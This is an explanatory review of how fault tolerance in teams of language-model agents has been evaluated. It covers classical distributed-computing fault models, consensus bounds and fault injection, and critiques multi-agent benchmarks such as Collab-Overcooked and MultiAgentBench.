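# How the fault tolerance of LLM-based multi-agent systems has been evaluated, and what the evaluations miss

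## What counts as a fault in a team of language-model agents?

An LLM-based multi-agent system is a group of software agents, each built on a large language model (LLM), that exchange messages to complete a shared task. Developers build such teams to write software, answer research questions and carry out office work. Any part of a team can go wrong. For example, a model can produce a false statement, a message can get lost, or a tool can stop responding. Fault tolerance is the ability to still deliver a correct result despite such faults. Researchers have tried to measure it with benchmarks, catalogues of failed runs, and experiments that cause faults on purpose.

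### Agents, teams and topologies

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An agent wraps such a model in a program that gives it standing instructions (a role, usually written in plain English), records the conversation, and turns the model's output into actions such as running code or opening a web page. Researchers usually call the model the backbone model, though *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the agent's "cognitive core". Researchers can swap one backbone for another without changing the roles, which helps them tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the system around it.

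Suppose a team of three agents is asked to write a function that totals invoices. The user wants tax included, the total rounded to the cent, and negative quantities refused. A planner turns the request into steps, a coder writes the function, and a tester tries it on sample invoices, then sends it back or releases it to the user. Real teams are similar. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six existing systems, including Self-collaboration, which has an analyst, a coder and a tester, and MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with five agents, the last of which is a test engineer.

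The pattern of who sends messages to whom is the team's topology. Huang and colleagues take three patterns from management science, which for the invoice team look like this:

- Linear: planner → coder → tester. Messages go one way only, so the coder cannot ask the planner what a step meant.
- Flat: planner ↔ coder ↔ tester. All messages can go both ways, and nobody is in charge.
- Hierarchical: planner → (coder ↔ tester). The planner hands the task down, and the other two work it out between them.

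These labels are used loosely, so two results about "flat" teams may concern quite different arrangements. Huang and colleagues also define the three patterns as mathematical graphs, but the definitions do not quite match their diagrams. In their flat graph every pair of agents exchanges messages, whereas the diagram has no link between planner and tester. Their hierarchical graph is a tree with one-way links, so it cannot include the exchange between coder and tester. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "flat" for a chain from planner to worker to verifier to final decision, plus a branch that carries the worker's evidence straight to the decision.

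### From fault to failure

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures in the presence of faults.

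In the invoice team, the coder sends the tester the finished function and, as evidence, a list of its requirements with a trial result for each. The fault occurs when the entry about negative quantities is lost on the way. The tester checks the two remaining requirements, finds both satisfied, and marks the function as fully tested. This incorrect mark is the error, which a second check could still correct before it affects anything outside the team. The team fails when the tester releases the function and it bills a customer for minus three chairs.

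Zhou and colleagues recorded a run of the same kind, using a task from a set of web tasks on a Reddit-like forum. They removed three required evidence fields from a worker agent's message to a verifier but left the message readable. The verifier accepted the message, although it should have rejected it under the task's rules, and the run failed with no sign of detection or repair. The text of the final answer still matched the expected one, so a benchmark that compared only the answer text would have marked the run as a success. The run counted as a failure because the task required the answer to rest on delivered evidence. Whether something is a failure depends on the specification, and Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

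The fault is also harder to identify than it seems. It could be the missing fields, or it could be the verifier's lack of an effective check for completeness. The verifier would have worked well enough as long as every message arrived whole. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault like the verifier's dormant until something activates it, and they call it a vulnerability if it lets an outside fault do harm. Both the missing fields and the missing check can correctly be called the fault, but they point to different repairs (a better channel for the first, a stricter verifier for the second).

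Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the coder misreads the plan and hands over a broken function, the coder has failed, and that failure is a fault for the tester and for the team. Avižienis and colleagues describe this chain, in which one component's failure becomes an external fault for the next. The team as a whole fails only if its final result is wrong or missing.

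Many errors never cause a failure. Another component may overwrite the bad value, the value may never be used, or the system may have a second copy of what was lost. Zhou and colleagues found 1,457 runs in which an injected fault visibly disturbed the team's later work but the task still succeeded, about a tenth of all runs with such a disturbance. Counting faults therefore doesn't measure how many failures occurred.

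### Silent failure

The invoice team gave its user a wrong function and no warning. A failure of this sort, a wrong final result with no error signal along the way, is a silent failure. (Older texts can mislead here. For Avižienis and colleagues a "silent failure" is one in which the system delivers nothing at all, and a wrong result without a warning is an "unsignaled" failure.)

Teams of language-model agents are prone to silent failures because the agents mostly exchange free text. Conventional distributed programs exchange messages in a fixed format, and a receiving program can reject a message that lacks a field. Jia and colleagues point out that a misread instruction or an invented fact raises no exception in a team of agents, so the next agent reads a fluent message and carries on.

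Zhou and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They injected faults into their teams' messages and examined 8,335 failed runs for which they had complete records of detection. Of these, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% among failures that followed a partly delivered message and 26.3% among those that followed altered content. They observed no silent failures when the evidence message never arrived or arrived after its deadline, since a missing message leaves an agent waiting, which the program detects. The overall figure depends on the mixture of faults the researchers chose to inject, so it is not an estimate of the rate for teams in ordinary use. The figure for partial messages also partly reflects the experiment's design, because the injected messages were meant to stay valid in form. The experiment does show that an agent assigned to verify evidence often let incomplete evidence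 through.

### Where faults arise

Faults in a team can start inside an agent, between agents, or in the tools and services on which the agents depend.

Jia and colleagues divide faults inside an agent into planning, memory, reasoning and action. The planner may include a step that needs a tool the team does not have. The program may trim the coder's conversation record when it grows too long, and the rounding rule may be lost. The coder may invent a tax rate. The tester may call the right tool with the wrong file name. In each case the component is running normally in the technical sense, which makes the classical vocabulary of faults hard to apply. A disk drive has a specification to check its behavior against, but a coder agent has only a paragraph of instructions, so for many tasks somebody has to judge whether its output was a fault or merely a poor choice.

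The obvious faults between agents are in their messages. A message can be lost, late, duplicated, incomplete, or delivered to the wrong agent. Other faults lie in how the designer has divided the work. Jia and colleagues create one by instructing a single agent to be both developer and tester, and another by telling an agent to accept everything from another agent without checking. The second is harmless until the other agent makes a mistake. They also place contradictory or vague user instructions in this group because all the agents share them, though one could equally say that such a fault comes from outside the team.

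Which of these faults can occur depends on the team's design. MAST, a catalogue of failures that Cemri and colleagues compiled from records of multi-agent runs, has a group for coordination breakdowns. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), this group includes conversation resets, drifting off the task and ignoring other agents' contributions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that some of the catalogue's entries, such as resets and the loss of the conversation history, apply only to agents that run in one shared process, and do not arise where each agent keeps its own context.

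The remaining faults occur in tools and services. The program that runs the tests may time out, a database may reject the agent's password, or the company that hosts the backbone model may suddenly change its interface. These faults are easy to confuse with an agent's bad tool call because both can produce the same error message, but they call for different responses. Retrying helps with a brief outage but not with a wrong file name.

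How common is each kind? Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, offer the nearest thing to a count. They drew a sample of 385 faults from the bug reports and code fixes of 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them by component:

| Component | Faults |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 |
| Context and memory | 67 |
| Tools and integration | 62 |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 |

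The four groups add up to 370, not 385. Infrastructure is by far the largest group, and missing or incompatible software packages are its largest item, with 72 faults. Only six faults in the sample involve coordinating concurrent work. Code in the MindsDB project suppressed the errors from a database deletion, so the system continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

These numbers cover the faults that developers report and repair, which are probably a poor guide to what goes wrong while a team is working. A package conflict stops the program, so someone files a report, but an invented tax rate usually goes unreported or is blamed on the model. The projects were also agent software in general, not only teams. When Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners about the scheme, most said that it covered the faults they had met, but the suggested additions included failures of meaning and coordination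 problems between agents, which a bug tracker is likely to miss.

### Capability, fault tolerance and security

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. HumanEval, for example, consists of 164 hand-written programming problems, and the usual score is a success rate, the share of problems for which the first program submitted works. Jia and colleagues report that MetaGPT scored 99.0% on HumanEval with GPT-5 as its underlying model and 89.0% with DeepSeek-V3.

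An average benchmark score measures capability, that is, success when nobody interferes and the environment works normally. Even under those conditions, it leaves out a good deal. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. Agents in a team also make mistakes that no experimenter introduced, and when the tester catches the coder's bug, the benchmark records only a success. The score therefore already includes some fault tolerance, but we cannot tell from it how much.

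Measuring fault tolerance requires specifying the faults, causing them, and comparing the results with and without them. Jia and colleagues define a robustness score as the share of the tasks solved without faults that the team still solves with a given fault. If team A solves 90 of 100 invoice tasks, and still solves 45 of those 90 when one message is lost, its score is 0.5. If team B solves only 60 but still solves 54 of them when a message is lost, its score is 0.9. Assuming neither team solves any new tasks under the fault, B solves more tasks than A when a message is lost, 54 to 45. But A solves more on average unless a message is lost in more than about 77% of runs. Choosing between the teams therefore requires knowing how often the fault occurs, in addition to their robustness scores.

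Rabanser and colleagues use a slightly different ratio for single agents: the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. A task that the agent solves only in the faulty run counts in its favour. Because language models' output varies from run to run, there will usually be a few such tasks, so the two measures can differ on the same data.

A fault-tolerance result holds only for the stated faults, so calling a system "robust" without naming a fault tells readers little. Most of the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested scored close to the maximum when tools timed out or returned errors, but many of the same models did noticeably worse when the instructions were merely rephrased.

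Security is resistance to an attacker. The classical taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues counts an attack as a malicious external fault, and distributed computing has long studied components that behave arbitrarily, including by lying (Byzantine faults), as well as components that stop (crash faults). But security also covers confidentiality. The invoice team could do its job perfectly and still leak the customer list, and its success rate would not reflect the leak. An attacker can also choose which fault to cause. A team that survives the loss of a random message nineteen times out of twenty offers little protection against someone who knows which message to remove.

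Rabanser and colleagues restrict their study to natural variation and accidental faults, and state that they do not evaluate attacks. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, describe the agents in their experiments as "clumsy or even malicious" and use the same injected mistakes to represent both. Inserting mistakes at a fixed rate models a clumsy agent reasonably well but a malicious one poorly, because a malicious agent could behave well until a single wrong line would do the most damage.

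## How does distributed computing establish that a system tolerates faults?

A distributed system is a group of running programs, or processes, that work on a shared task and communicate only by messages. Before researchers claim that a system tolerates faults, they state what a faulty process may do, which is called the fault model. An agent that makes accidental mistakes and a malicious agent belong to different fault models. Researchers then support the claim by proving that an algorithm gives the right result as long as the faults stay within the stated limits, or by causing faults in the finished program and checking what happens.

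### Fault models

A fault model states which components may fail, how they may fail, and how many may fail at once. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson note in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that faults that are frequent or severe enough will overwhelm any protocol (the rules by which processes exchange messages). The most one can ask, then, is that a protocol tolerate a prescribed number of expected faults, usually written *f*.

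The classical literature ranks faults by how much freedom they give the faulty process:

- **Crash.** The process works correctly until it stops, and then sends nothing more. In the invoice team, the coder stops replying.
- **Omission.** The process follows its instructions, but some of the messages it should send or receive disappear. The coder replies to the planner, and its message to the tester never leaves.
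- **Timing.** A response comes outside the permitted time, usually too late. The coder's function arrives after the tester has given up waiting.
- **Byzantine.** The process may do anything at all. The coder may tell the planner that the function refuses negative quantities and tell the tester that nobody asked for this. Sending different messages to different recipients when all should get the same one is called equivocation.

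Each kind of fault includes the one before it. Andreasson's lecture slides, *Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe a crash as an omission fault that affects every response, and an omission as a timing fault with an infinite delay. An algorithm that tolerates *f* Byzantine processes therefore also tolerates *f* crashed ones. In *Atomic broadcast*, Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1995) used this ordering to derive a family of protocols that keep the same data on every correct processor. They began with omission faults, then covered timing faults, and then Byzantine faults that digital signatures can expose.

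A fault can be Byzantine whether or not it is intentional. An agent that sends an invented tax rate without meaning to deceive has still sent a wrong value, and crash, omission and timing models don't cover wrong values. Many ordinary language model mistakes therefore belong to the most severe class of faults, although an agent that errs by accident will rarely behave as badly as that class allows.

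### Assumptions about time

A process waiting for a message cannot observe whether the sender has crashed or is slow. Whether it can infer a crash from a missing message depends on what the designers assume about delay.

In a synchronous system, every message arrives within a known maximum time, and one process can run faster than another only by a known limit. Silence beyond the maximum time therefore means that something is faulty. An asynchronous system has no such limits, so silence is not proof of a fault. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies systems between these extremes. In one version, a maximum delay exists but the designers do not know it. In another, they know the maximum delay, but it holds only from an unknown moment onward, called the global stabilization time. Before that moment, messages may arrive late or not at all.

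Dwork and colleagues reject the approach of choosing a timeout and treating every process that misses it as faulty, because a timeout that is too short could soon make every process count as faulty. The guarantees cover only correct processes, so they would then cover none. Anyone testing a team of language-model agents has to make the same choice. If an agent needs ten seconds for one request and four minutes for the next, a one-minute timeout counts it as crashed when it is only slow, and the test result then depends on the timeout as much as on the team.

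### Agreement, validity and termination

Much of the theory concerns a single problem, consensus. Each process starts with a value, and the correct processes must settle on one value between them. Suppose that several reviewers examine the invoice function and each starts with an opinion, "release" or "hold". A consensus protocol has to meet three conditions:

- **Agreement:** no two correct processes decide differently.
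- **Validity:** if all processes start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- **Termination:** every correct process eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are safety conditions, which require that nothing wrong is ever decided, while termination is a liveness condition, which requires that something is eventually decided. Either kind is easy to satisfy alone. Reviewers who never decide anything satisfy both safety conditions but not termination. Reviewers who always decide "release" satisfy agreement and termination, but they violate validity whenever all of them started with "hold".

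Validity conditions vary in strength. Dwork and colleagues distinguish strong unanimity, the condition given above, from weak unanimity, which applies only if no process is faulty. Under weak unanimity, a protocol still counts as correct even if a single faulty reviewer leads the others away from an opinion they all held at the start.

Neither version requires the decision to be true. Lamport, Shostak and Pease acknowledge in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, consensus can only ensure that all processors use the same meaningless reading. They recommend several separate sensors for important inputs, but note that the processors must still agree on what each sensor reported. A reliable system built from copies therefore needs agreement, because even working copies can give different outputs if they start from different inputs.

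### Three generals and four

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that three processors are too few to tolerate one that sends false information. According to a later note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three were enough. The assumption was natural, since two correct processors outvote one faulty one.

Lamport and colleagues retell the problem as a story about an army. A commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Every message arrives unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent it and can tell if an expected message is missing. The messages are "oral", meaning that a lieutenant who passes on an order can misreport it and the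 listener cannot check.

Take a commander and two lieutenants, and follow what Lieutenant 1 hears.

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander said retreat." Lieutenant 1 has now heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from his colleague. The commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
2. The commander is a traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander said retreat." Lieutenant 1 has heard exactly the same two messages as in case 1, so he must again attack.

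In case 2, Lieutenant 2 hears "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1. He would hear the same if the commander were loyal and had ordered a retreat while Lieutenant 1 lied, so to be safe he has to retreat. One loyal lieutenant then attacks and the other retreats, which breaks the rule that they must obey the same order.

Pease and colleagues proved that the impossibility result holds even if the processors can exchange messages for an unlimited number of rounds, because the traitor can keep both stories consistent. Lamport and colleagues showed that the problem remains unsolvable even under a weaker requirement, that the lieutenants attack within ten minutes of one another.

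A third lieutenant makes the problem solvable. The commander sends his order to all three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three reports he has received. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, while Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who says "retreat". Lieutenants 1 and 2 each receive "attack" from the commander and from each other, and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, so both attack.

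If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully. Suppose he sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3:

| | Direct order | Reports from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |

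All three hold the same set of reports, so they reach the same decision whatever the commander sent, without having to work out who the traitor is.

Coping with *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals. The proof relies on the fact that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose some method allowed six generals to cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would still work. Three generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which contradicts the earlier result.

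Tolerating faults requires extra messages as well as extra members. The four generals exchange nine messages, three from the commander and two from each lieutenant. With seven generals, two of them traitors, the lieutenants must also report what others told them about the order, and the same algorithm takes 156 messages.

When there are exactly 3*f* + 1 generals, this algorithm also needs a direct link between every pair. A loyal commander whose only route to a lieutenant passes through a traitor has no guarantee that his order arrives. In a linear team of planner, coder and tester, the planner is in the same position if the tester receives the planner's request only through the coder.

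### What signatures change

Digital signatures prevent one process from misquoting another. Pease and colleagues attach to each value an "authenticator", which is data that only the value's originator can produce and every recipient can check. They note that when faults are caused by random errors rather than an intelligent opponent, a mapping that scrambles the data in a suitable way often suffices.

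In case 1 of the three-generals example, Lieutenant 2 can't produce a "retreat" order with the commander's signature, so Lieutenant 1 ignores his claim and attacks. In case 2, the lieutenants show each other their orders. Both see that the commander signed an "attack" and a "retreat", so they know he is a traitor and apply a rule fixed in advance, such as to retreat. Signatures therefore let three generals tolerate one traitor. More generally, in a synchronous system signatures allow agreement with any number of traitors, provided that the loyal generals can reach one another without going through a traitor, who could refuse to pass on an order even though he can't alter it.

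The note on Pease and colleagues' paper instead gives 2*f* + 1 processors as sufficient with signatures. The two figures differ because they apply to different tasks. With signatures, loyal lieutenants can agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are, but a system that then takes a majority vote over its members' own results needs more correct members than faulty ones.

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is correct. If the coder signs an invented tax rate, the tester's signature check will still pass.

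### Why the bounds are 2*f* + 1 and 3*f* + 1

The best-known bound for crash faults is that tolerating *f* crashes requires 2*f* + 1 replicas, or copies of the same service. Paxos and related consensus protocols use this bound and work in partially synchronous systems. The bound follows from how groups of replicas overlap. If *f* of *n* replicas may have crashed, a replica can't wait for more than *n* − *f* answers. Suppose one group of *n* − *f* replicas supports "release" and another group of the same size is later asked to support "hold". To prevent both from succeeding, the groups must share at least one replica, which has a record of its earlier support. Two groups of this size may share as few as *n* − 2*f* replicas, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1.

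If faulty replicas can send conflicting messages, one shared member is not enough, because it may vote for both values. The two groups must share at least *f* + 1 members, so that at least one of them is correct. Their smallest possible overlap is *n* − 2*f*, so *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. With four replicas, one of them faulty, any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of these is correct. With three replicas, two groups of two may share only the faulty one.

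Dwork and colleagues compare the number of processes needed under different assumptions about time:

| Fault model | Synchronous | Partially synchronous messages | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or omission | any number of faults | 2*f* + 1 | not even one fault |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number of faults | 3*f* + 1 | not even one fault |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | not even one fault |

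Signatures let a system tolerate many more liars when message delays have a known limit, but they do not increase the number when messages are only partially synchronous. A liar can still sign two contradictory statements, and slow messages can keep the recipients from comparing them before they have to act. So a claim such as "seven agents tolerate two liars" is incomplete without its assumptions about signatures and delay.

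The bounds also show only that some correct algorithm exists. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, stress that the bounds do not guarantee agreement among processes that follow an arbitrary policy. In their experiments, language-model agents often failed to agree even when enough of them were honest.

### The impossibility result of 1985

The last column of the table is based on the theorem of Fischer and colleagues, which shows that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in a fully asynchronous system if even one process may crash without notice. This holds even if no process lies and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, although delivery may take arbitrarily long.

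The proof concerns situations in which the system could still decide either 0 or 1. It has two steps.

First, some starting situation must be open, meaning that either outcome is still possible. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the outcome. Since each outcome follows from some set of starting values, one can change the values one process at a time until the outcome flips. The starting situations just before and after the flip differ only in the value held by one process, *p*, yet lead to different decisions. If *p* crashes before it does anything, the other processes have the same information in both situations and must make the same decision, which is a contradiction.

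Second, the decision can stay open forever. Fischer and colleagues show that from any situation where the decision is open, and for any waiting message, some order of events delivers that message and still leaves the decision open. This can repeat endlessly, so that every process keeps running and every message arrives, yet no process ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, because it means the processes cannot wait for any particular process to respond.

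"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" shows that every asynchronous protocol for databases that must agree on whether to save or discard a transaction has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the delay of a single process can make the whole system wait indefinitely. The paper also gives a protocol that works if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run. A test that removes an agent before work begins is therefore much milder than one that removes it halfway through, even though both count as a single crash.

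Practical systems deal with the theorem by keeping safety and giving up the guarantee of termination. A typical system uses timeouts to guess which processes have crashed. A wrong guess may waste time or stop progress, but the protocol still prevents two conflicting decisions. When the network becomes stable, the guesses improve and the processes decide. The Dijkstra Prize citation (DISC, 2007) credits the work of Dwork and colleagues with helping people understand that a system can remain safe at all times and make progress in stable periods. Another approach lets processes make random choices and requires termination only with probability 1.

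Dwork and colleagues explain why these two demands fit together. If a protocol broke a safety condition, it would do so at a definite moment, and the network could still become stable afterwards. The protocol would therefore also be incorrect in a system that eventually stabilizes. A protocol that is correct in such systems must stay safe however long the network takes to stabilize, though it need not reach a decision while messages are slow.

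### Testing the finished program

A proof applies to an algorithm under certain assumptions, but the program that implements the algorithm may contain a bug or run on a network that violates those assumptions. Engineers therefore also use fault injection, in which they cause faults on purpose and observe how the system responds. Zhou and colleagues explain in their review of the method that many communication faults are too rare, timing-dependent or dangerous to wait for. Early tools imitated hardware faults by changing values in a processor or its memory. Later tools work on distributed software. For example, NetEm delays, drops, duplicates or corrupts real network traffic, and Gremlin interferes with messages between the small services that make up a web application. FATE tries combinations of failures at the points where a program reads or writes data.

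The traditional measure is coverage, the probability that the system handles a fault correctly, given that the fault has occurred. If engineers inject 300 faults and the system handles all of them, its coverage may still be below 100%, because a system that fails on 1% of faults would handle all 300 about one time in twenty. The estimate also applies only to faults like those in the sample. A test with 300 lost messages, for example, doesn't measure how the system handles a process that sends false information. Faults injected into parts of the program that never run don't test the system either, so if half of the 300 are of this kind, the effective sample is only 150.

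For this last reason, experimenters check that each fault took effect. Zhou and colleagues compare the message sent with the message received, and if a run ends before the chosen message is due, they record the fault as not applied. They also route the messages of their fault-free runs through the same interception program, which passes them on unchanged. Otherwise, a delay or a bug in the program could look like an effect of the fault.

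Most fault injection takes place in a test environment. Chaos engineering, which engineers at Netflix popularized, injects faults into systems that are serving real users. The engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of orders completed per minute, and predict that it will hold steady. They then shut down a server or slow a connection for a small part of the traffic, and compare the measure for that traffic with the measure for undisturbed traffic. This catches weaknesses that a test environment lacks, such as an unexpected dependence on another company's service. But an aggregate such as orders per minute can stay level while a few orders are wrong without triggering an error.

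Jepsen, a project run by the engineer Kyle Kingsbury, looks for such wrong results. Its tests run many clients against a distributed database while cutting network connections, pausing processes and shifting clocks. They record when each request started and ended and what it returned. A checker then compares this history with a consistency model, which is a rule about which histories are allowed. For example, one model requires each operation to appear to happen at one instant between its start and its end. Suppose a value is 0, one client writes 1 and receives confirmation, and another client then reads 0. This history violates the model because the read started after the write had finished and should have returned 1, yet neither client saw an error.

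Kingsbury's January 2020 analysis of etcd 3.4.3 shows how much the result can depend on which function one tests. etcd is a database that other distributed systems use to store settings and coordinate work. Its ordinary reads, writes and transactions remained consistent through pauses, crashes, clock errors and broken connections. However, two clients could hold the same lock at once, even in a healthy cluster, though a lock is supposed to let only one client at a time work on something.

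The cause is the difficulty of telling a slow process from a dead one. An etcd client holds a lock only as long as it keeps renewing a time-limited lease. If it pauses for too long, the lease expires and etcd gives the lock to another client. This keeps the system running if the first client has crashed. But if the first client was only slow, it resumes as though it still held the lock, so two clients can act as its holder at the same time. A bug made the problem worse because etcd did not recheck that a waiting client's own lease was still valid before giving it the lock.

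A Jepsen test can find a violation but can't prove that there are none. Its results are still unusually firm, because the consistency model defines in advance what counts as a violation.

A system can also hide a fault without detecting it. The four generals reach agreement without learning who the traitor is, and Pease and colleagues state that their algorithm need not identify the faulty processors. This is a weakness in a system meant to run for years. Four replicas can hide only one that sends false messages, so someone has to notice that replica and replace it before a second one fails. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* therefore discusses how to remove faulty replicas and bring repaired ones back, as well as the protocols that keep the remaining replicas consistent.

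### Six requirements for a test of fault tolerance

No single classical text lists what a test of fault tolerance must contain, but the practices described above imply six requirements:

1. **The test states its fault model.** It names the components that may fail, how they fail and how many do so at once, together with the assumptions about delay and signatures.
2. **The experimenter imposes the faults and confirms that they took effect.** Mistakes that happen to occur differ in number and kind from one system to the next, and a fault that never reached its target provides no evidence of tolerance.
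3. **Each faulty run has matched runs without the fault, and the experimenter repeats both.** If a team solves a task in only seven of ten undisturbed runs, one failure after an injected fault reveals almost nothing about the fault.
4. **The number and severity of the faults rise until the system breaks.** A system of seven replicas that survives one liar may tolerate one or two, and only a further test can tell.
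5. **The test scores safety and liveness separately.** A wrong answer and a missing answer are both failures in a single success rate, although a user can respond to a missing answer by asking again and may act on a wrong one without knowing it.
6. **The test measures detection, recovery and their cost.** It records whether the system noticed the fault, how long it took to return to normal service, and how many extra messages, model calls or replicas this required.

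## What do the earlier multi-agent benchmarks measure?

The first benchmarks for teams of language-model agents were designed to measure how well a team works when every member does its part, which includes dividing the work sensibly and telling the others what they need to know. With one partial exception, they don't deliberately introduce faults, so most of the six requirements don't apply. But some meet part of a requirement, and several include faults that the agents cause themselves.

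### Tests built for one agent

Many studies of teams test them only on benchmarks written for a single model or agent, such as the programming problems of HumanEval or the interactive tasks of AgentBench. For example, *AMAS* (2025), which presents a method for adapting a team's topology to the task, uses HumanEval, crossword puzzles, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and a game of combining four numbers to reach 24.

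The tests have known right answers, and results for single models already exist, so researchers can see whether a team is worth its extra cost. But the scores don't show what each agent contributed. If the coder in the invoice team can write a correct function straight from the user's request, the team gets the same score whether the planner and tester helped, repeated what the coder said, or did nothing. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that task scores alone cannot support claims about whether information was delivered.

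This becomes a bigger problem when experimenters inject faults. Suppose an experimenter deletes the planner's message and the team still solves 88 of the 90 tasks it solved before, for a robustness score of 0.98. If the coder never needed the message, the score is high because the tasks were easy, and it doesn't measure how well the team copes with losing a message it needs.

### Tasks that one agent cannot finish

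Even some benchmarks made for teams let one agent complete a task alone. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the cooking game CuisineWorld as an example, and designed their own benchmark, *Collab-Overcooked*, to prevent this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work in a simulated kitchen. Alice has the chopping board and the blender, Bob has the pot and the oven, and they can pass things to each other only over a shared counter. Only one of them knows the recipe. The 30 tasks are divided into six levels of difficulty by the minimum number of collaborative actions they require.

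Besides the success rate, Sun and colleagues measure progress by comparing each agent's actions with a reference sequence. If the reference has *m* actions, and the agent performed *n* actions of which *d* match the reference in the right order, the score is

(1 + β²)*d* / (*m* + β²*n*), with β = 0.95.

An agent that performs ten actions, six of which match the eight reference actions, scores 0.67. Two other measures count how often an agent's requests for help, and its responses to such requests, move the task forward.

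GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested, solved 94% of the easiest tasks and 4% of the hardest. Ten human participants did almost perfectly at every level. Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making them. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Because the scoring formula has *n* in the denominator, every extra action lowers the score, even a precaution such as Alice putting a second onion on the counter in case Bob drops the first. The kitchen program also checks every action and returns an error message if the action is impossible, so that the agent can try again. The program therefore detects some of the errors that a team would otherwise have to detect itself.

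HiddenBench makes agents depend on each other for facts instead of equipment. It uses the hidden-profile task from social psychology, in which each member of a group knows only some of the relevant facts and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. The group can choose wrongly even when every agent works normally, because agents may never mention what they alone know.

### Milestones and coordination scores

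*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. In four of its six scenarios, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building a structure in Minecraft, finding the causes of database errors, or developing software. Each of these four has 100 test cases. The database scenario always has five agents, each specializing in one possible cause. The agents' goals conflict in the other two scenarios, which are bargaining and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them.

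The framework supports four topologies:

- **Star:** one planner gives tasks to all the other agents and collects their results.
- **Tree:** a top planner delegates to lower planners, which direct the agents below them.
- **Chain:** each agent passes its decision to the next.
- **Graph:** the agents form a network and communicate directly with one another.

Zhu and colleagues measure progress by dividing each task into milestones. During the run, a language model records which milestones the team has reached and which agents contributed to each. An agent's indicator is the number of milestones it contributed to divided by the total number of milestones, and the team's indicator is the average over its agents. Suppose the invoice team has four milestones, and the planner contributed to one, the coder to three and the tester to two. Their indicators are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, so the team's is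 0.5.

This average can fall as a team grows, even if the team works just as well. If only one agent contributes to each milestone, a team of three that reaches every milestone has an indicator of 1/3, while a team of seven has 1/7. Zhu and colleagues found that the indicator fell as they increased the number of agents from one to seven in the research scenario. They attributed this to the growing complexity of collaboration, but some of the fall may come from dividing by more agents.

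They score the quality of the final result separately, using fixed rules for some scenarios and a language model's judgment for others. They also score coordination by having a language model rate the team's communication and its planning on a five-point scale. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20 in the reported results.

A high coordination score turns out to be no guarantee of a good result. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the best coordination score of the five models, 75, with a task score of 0.21 out of 100. In the coding scenario, the two rankings are exact opposites:

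| Model | Coding task score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | 76.2 |

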